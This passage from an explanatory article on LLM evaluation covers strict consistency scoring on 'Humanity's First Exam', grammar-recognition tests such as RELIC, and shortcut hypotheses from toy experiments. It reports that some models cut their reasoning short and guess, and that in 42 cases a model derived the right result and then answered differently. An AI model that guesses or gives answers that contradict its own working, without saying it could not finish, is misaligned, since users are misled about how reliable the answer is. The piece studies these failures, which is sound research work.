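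The researchers estimate this chance from the six tries. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. One wrong answer in six reduces the result to 5/15, or a third, and two reduce it to 1/15. The researchers multiply the results for the four questions to get the score for the family.

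GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and independently, it would have got sixteen in a row right about 70 per cent of the time, but it did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed, and the rest from questions it sometimes missed.

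The headline figure is also a weaker measure of rule-following than it seems, because 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception. On questions about mathematics and symbol manipulation, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent by the strict measure. Such scores can depend heavily on written reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 per cent on these questions at high effort and 55.1 per cent at low effort. Its reasoning on the whole test averaged 6,616 tokens at high effort and 29 at low effort.

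Smaller models still make mistakes on simple written procedures. They accounted for 111 of the 132 cases in which a model failed a question this way. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different answer, which resembles the mismatch between steps and answers in the letter puzzles.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions. The study also has no comparable score for people. Individual volunteers got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, but nobody asked them the same question several times or gave them the variants.

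### Measuring rare mistakes with a grammar

Writing easy questions in ordinary language proved difficult. Of 251 families that had passed a check with human volunteers, Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults. In the families they kept, supposedly equivalent questions could still differ greatly in difficulty. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which received 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 out of 324 for the other three variants combined.

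Renaming the symbols in a formal grammar produces an equivalent question. The derivations stay the same, so any consistent change in accuracy must come from the names or their tokenisation. A parser can grade every answer, whereas Kelly and colleagues relied on a language model as judge.

A large supply of questions also matters because rare errors take many trials to measure. If a model answers n independent questions without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in a thousand questions therefore takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A program can easily generate that many grammar questions.

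Researchers can also vary the number of steps, which is hard to do with ordinary questions because it is rarely clear what counts as a step. If accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict, something else is probably happening, such as the change from parsing to guessing in RELIC. Grammars written as text can't test image reading, which caused most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam.

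### Rules in ordinary language

Petty and colleagues present language recognition as a formal analogue of following instructions. The analogy works well for literal instructions, such as the required format of a command, but many ordinary instructions are less exact. Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant to keep replies short, explain every refused refund in full, and never give out customers' addresses. "Short" has no exact limit, and a full explanation may be long. If a customer who has proved their identity asks where their own parcel went, the third rule literally forbids an answer, but its purpose is presumably to protect customers from other people. A good assistant has to consider why the shop made the rule, and may need to ask.

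Two grammar rules for the same symbol can't conflict, because they are alternatives. Adding a rule can make more strings valid but never makes a valid string invalid. Instructions often work the other way, since a new one may forbid something that earlier ones allowed.

Testers could come closer by requiring a string to satisfy two grammars at once. One grammar might require equal numbers of a's and b's followed by any number of c's, and the other any number of a's followed by equal numbers of b's and c's. Both are context-free, but the strings that satisfy both are aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no context-free grammar can generate. A program can still check the two requirements separately. But the grammars provide no reason to prefer one requirement when no answer can satisfy both, and the impossible prompts for aⁿbⁿ had no right answer for the same reason.

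Humanity's First Exam includes questions about implied meaning and practical intent in only 3 of its 136 families. In the broader category of reasoning and language, the best strict score was 88.9 per cent, about nine points lower than in mathematics and symbols. With only 18 families in that category, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the score runs from 72 to 100 per cent, so the gap may not be real.

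A model that misapplies a short, explicit grammar despite having enough room to work is likely to have trouble with long literal instructions too. A high RELIC score is not evidence of good judgement about vague or conflicting instructions. Most instructions don't require a search through thousands of possible derivations, so a model with a low score isn't necessarily a bad assistant. Petty and colleagues note that their largest grammars are orders of magnitude smaller than those of common programming languages, yet models write Python very well. Programming languages are usually designed to be easy to parse, and models have been trained on an enormous number of examples.

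### Hypotheses about mechanisms and results that expire

Toy languages are more useful for suggesting why models fail than for predicting their scores. Yang and colleagues found that models can learn shortcuts from text that is irrelevant to the current subproblem. Their theory suggests a test that also works on commercial models. If the correct answer depends only on the subproblem, changing the surrounding text shouldn't change the model's answer. A researcher could put the same grammar and string after a series of questions whose answers were all Yes, then after a series whose answers were all No. If the answer consistently changes with the series, the model must be relying partly on the earlier questions.

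The hypothesis still has to be tested on the larger system. In Yang and colleagues' toy experiment, models did better when irrelevant text was hidden, while on ARC-AGI-3, preserving earlier reasoning raised scores. These results are compatible, because rules discovered in one level of a game remain useful in the next. But the toy experiment alone could not have shown how much an agent should remember, and concluding from it that less context is always better would have led to the wrong prediction for ARC-AGI-3.

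In Humanity's First Exam, about 8 per cent of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise, as when a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. This looks like the kind of shortcut that toy experiments are designed to produce. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because another language model classified the errors and the training data is secret.

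The argument that toy results go out of date is strong for scores. Newer models overturned part of the finding about three-state machines within months, and coding agents did the same for the esoteric languages. The mathematical limits, however, still apply to newer models. The minimum number of steps for recognition in general grows with string length to the power 1.7, so for a given model and grammar, ten times as many steps allow strings at most about 3.9 times as long, or 2.2 times with the standard cubic algorithm. Any model without tools will eventually reach a length it can't handle, but finding that length for current models requires a new test.

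The software for generating tests also remains useful. Petty and colleagues recommend its near-miss strings for testing more capable models. A repeat of RELIC with late-2026 models should measure how long a string they can handle and whether they still write less and start guessing on hard questions. If they still do, newer models fail in the same way as older ones, only on harder questions. If they keep working until they run out of tokens, or report that they can't finish, the explanation from 2025 no longer applies to them.
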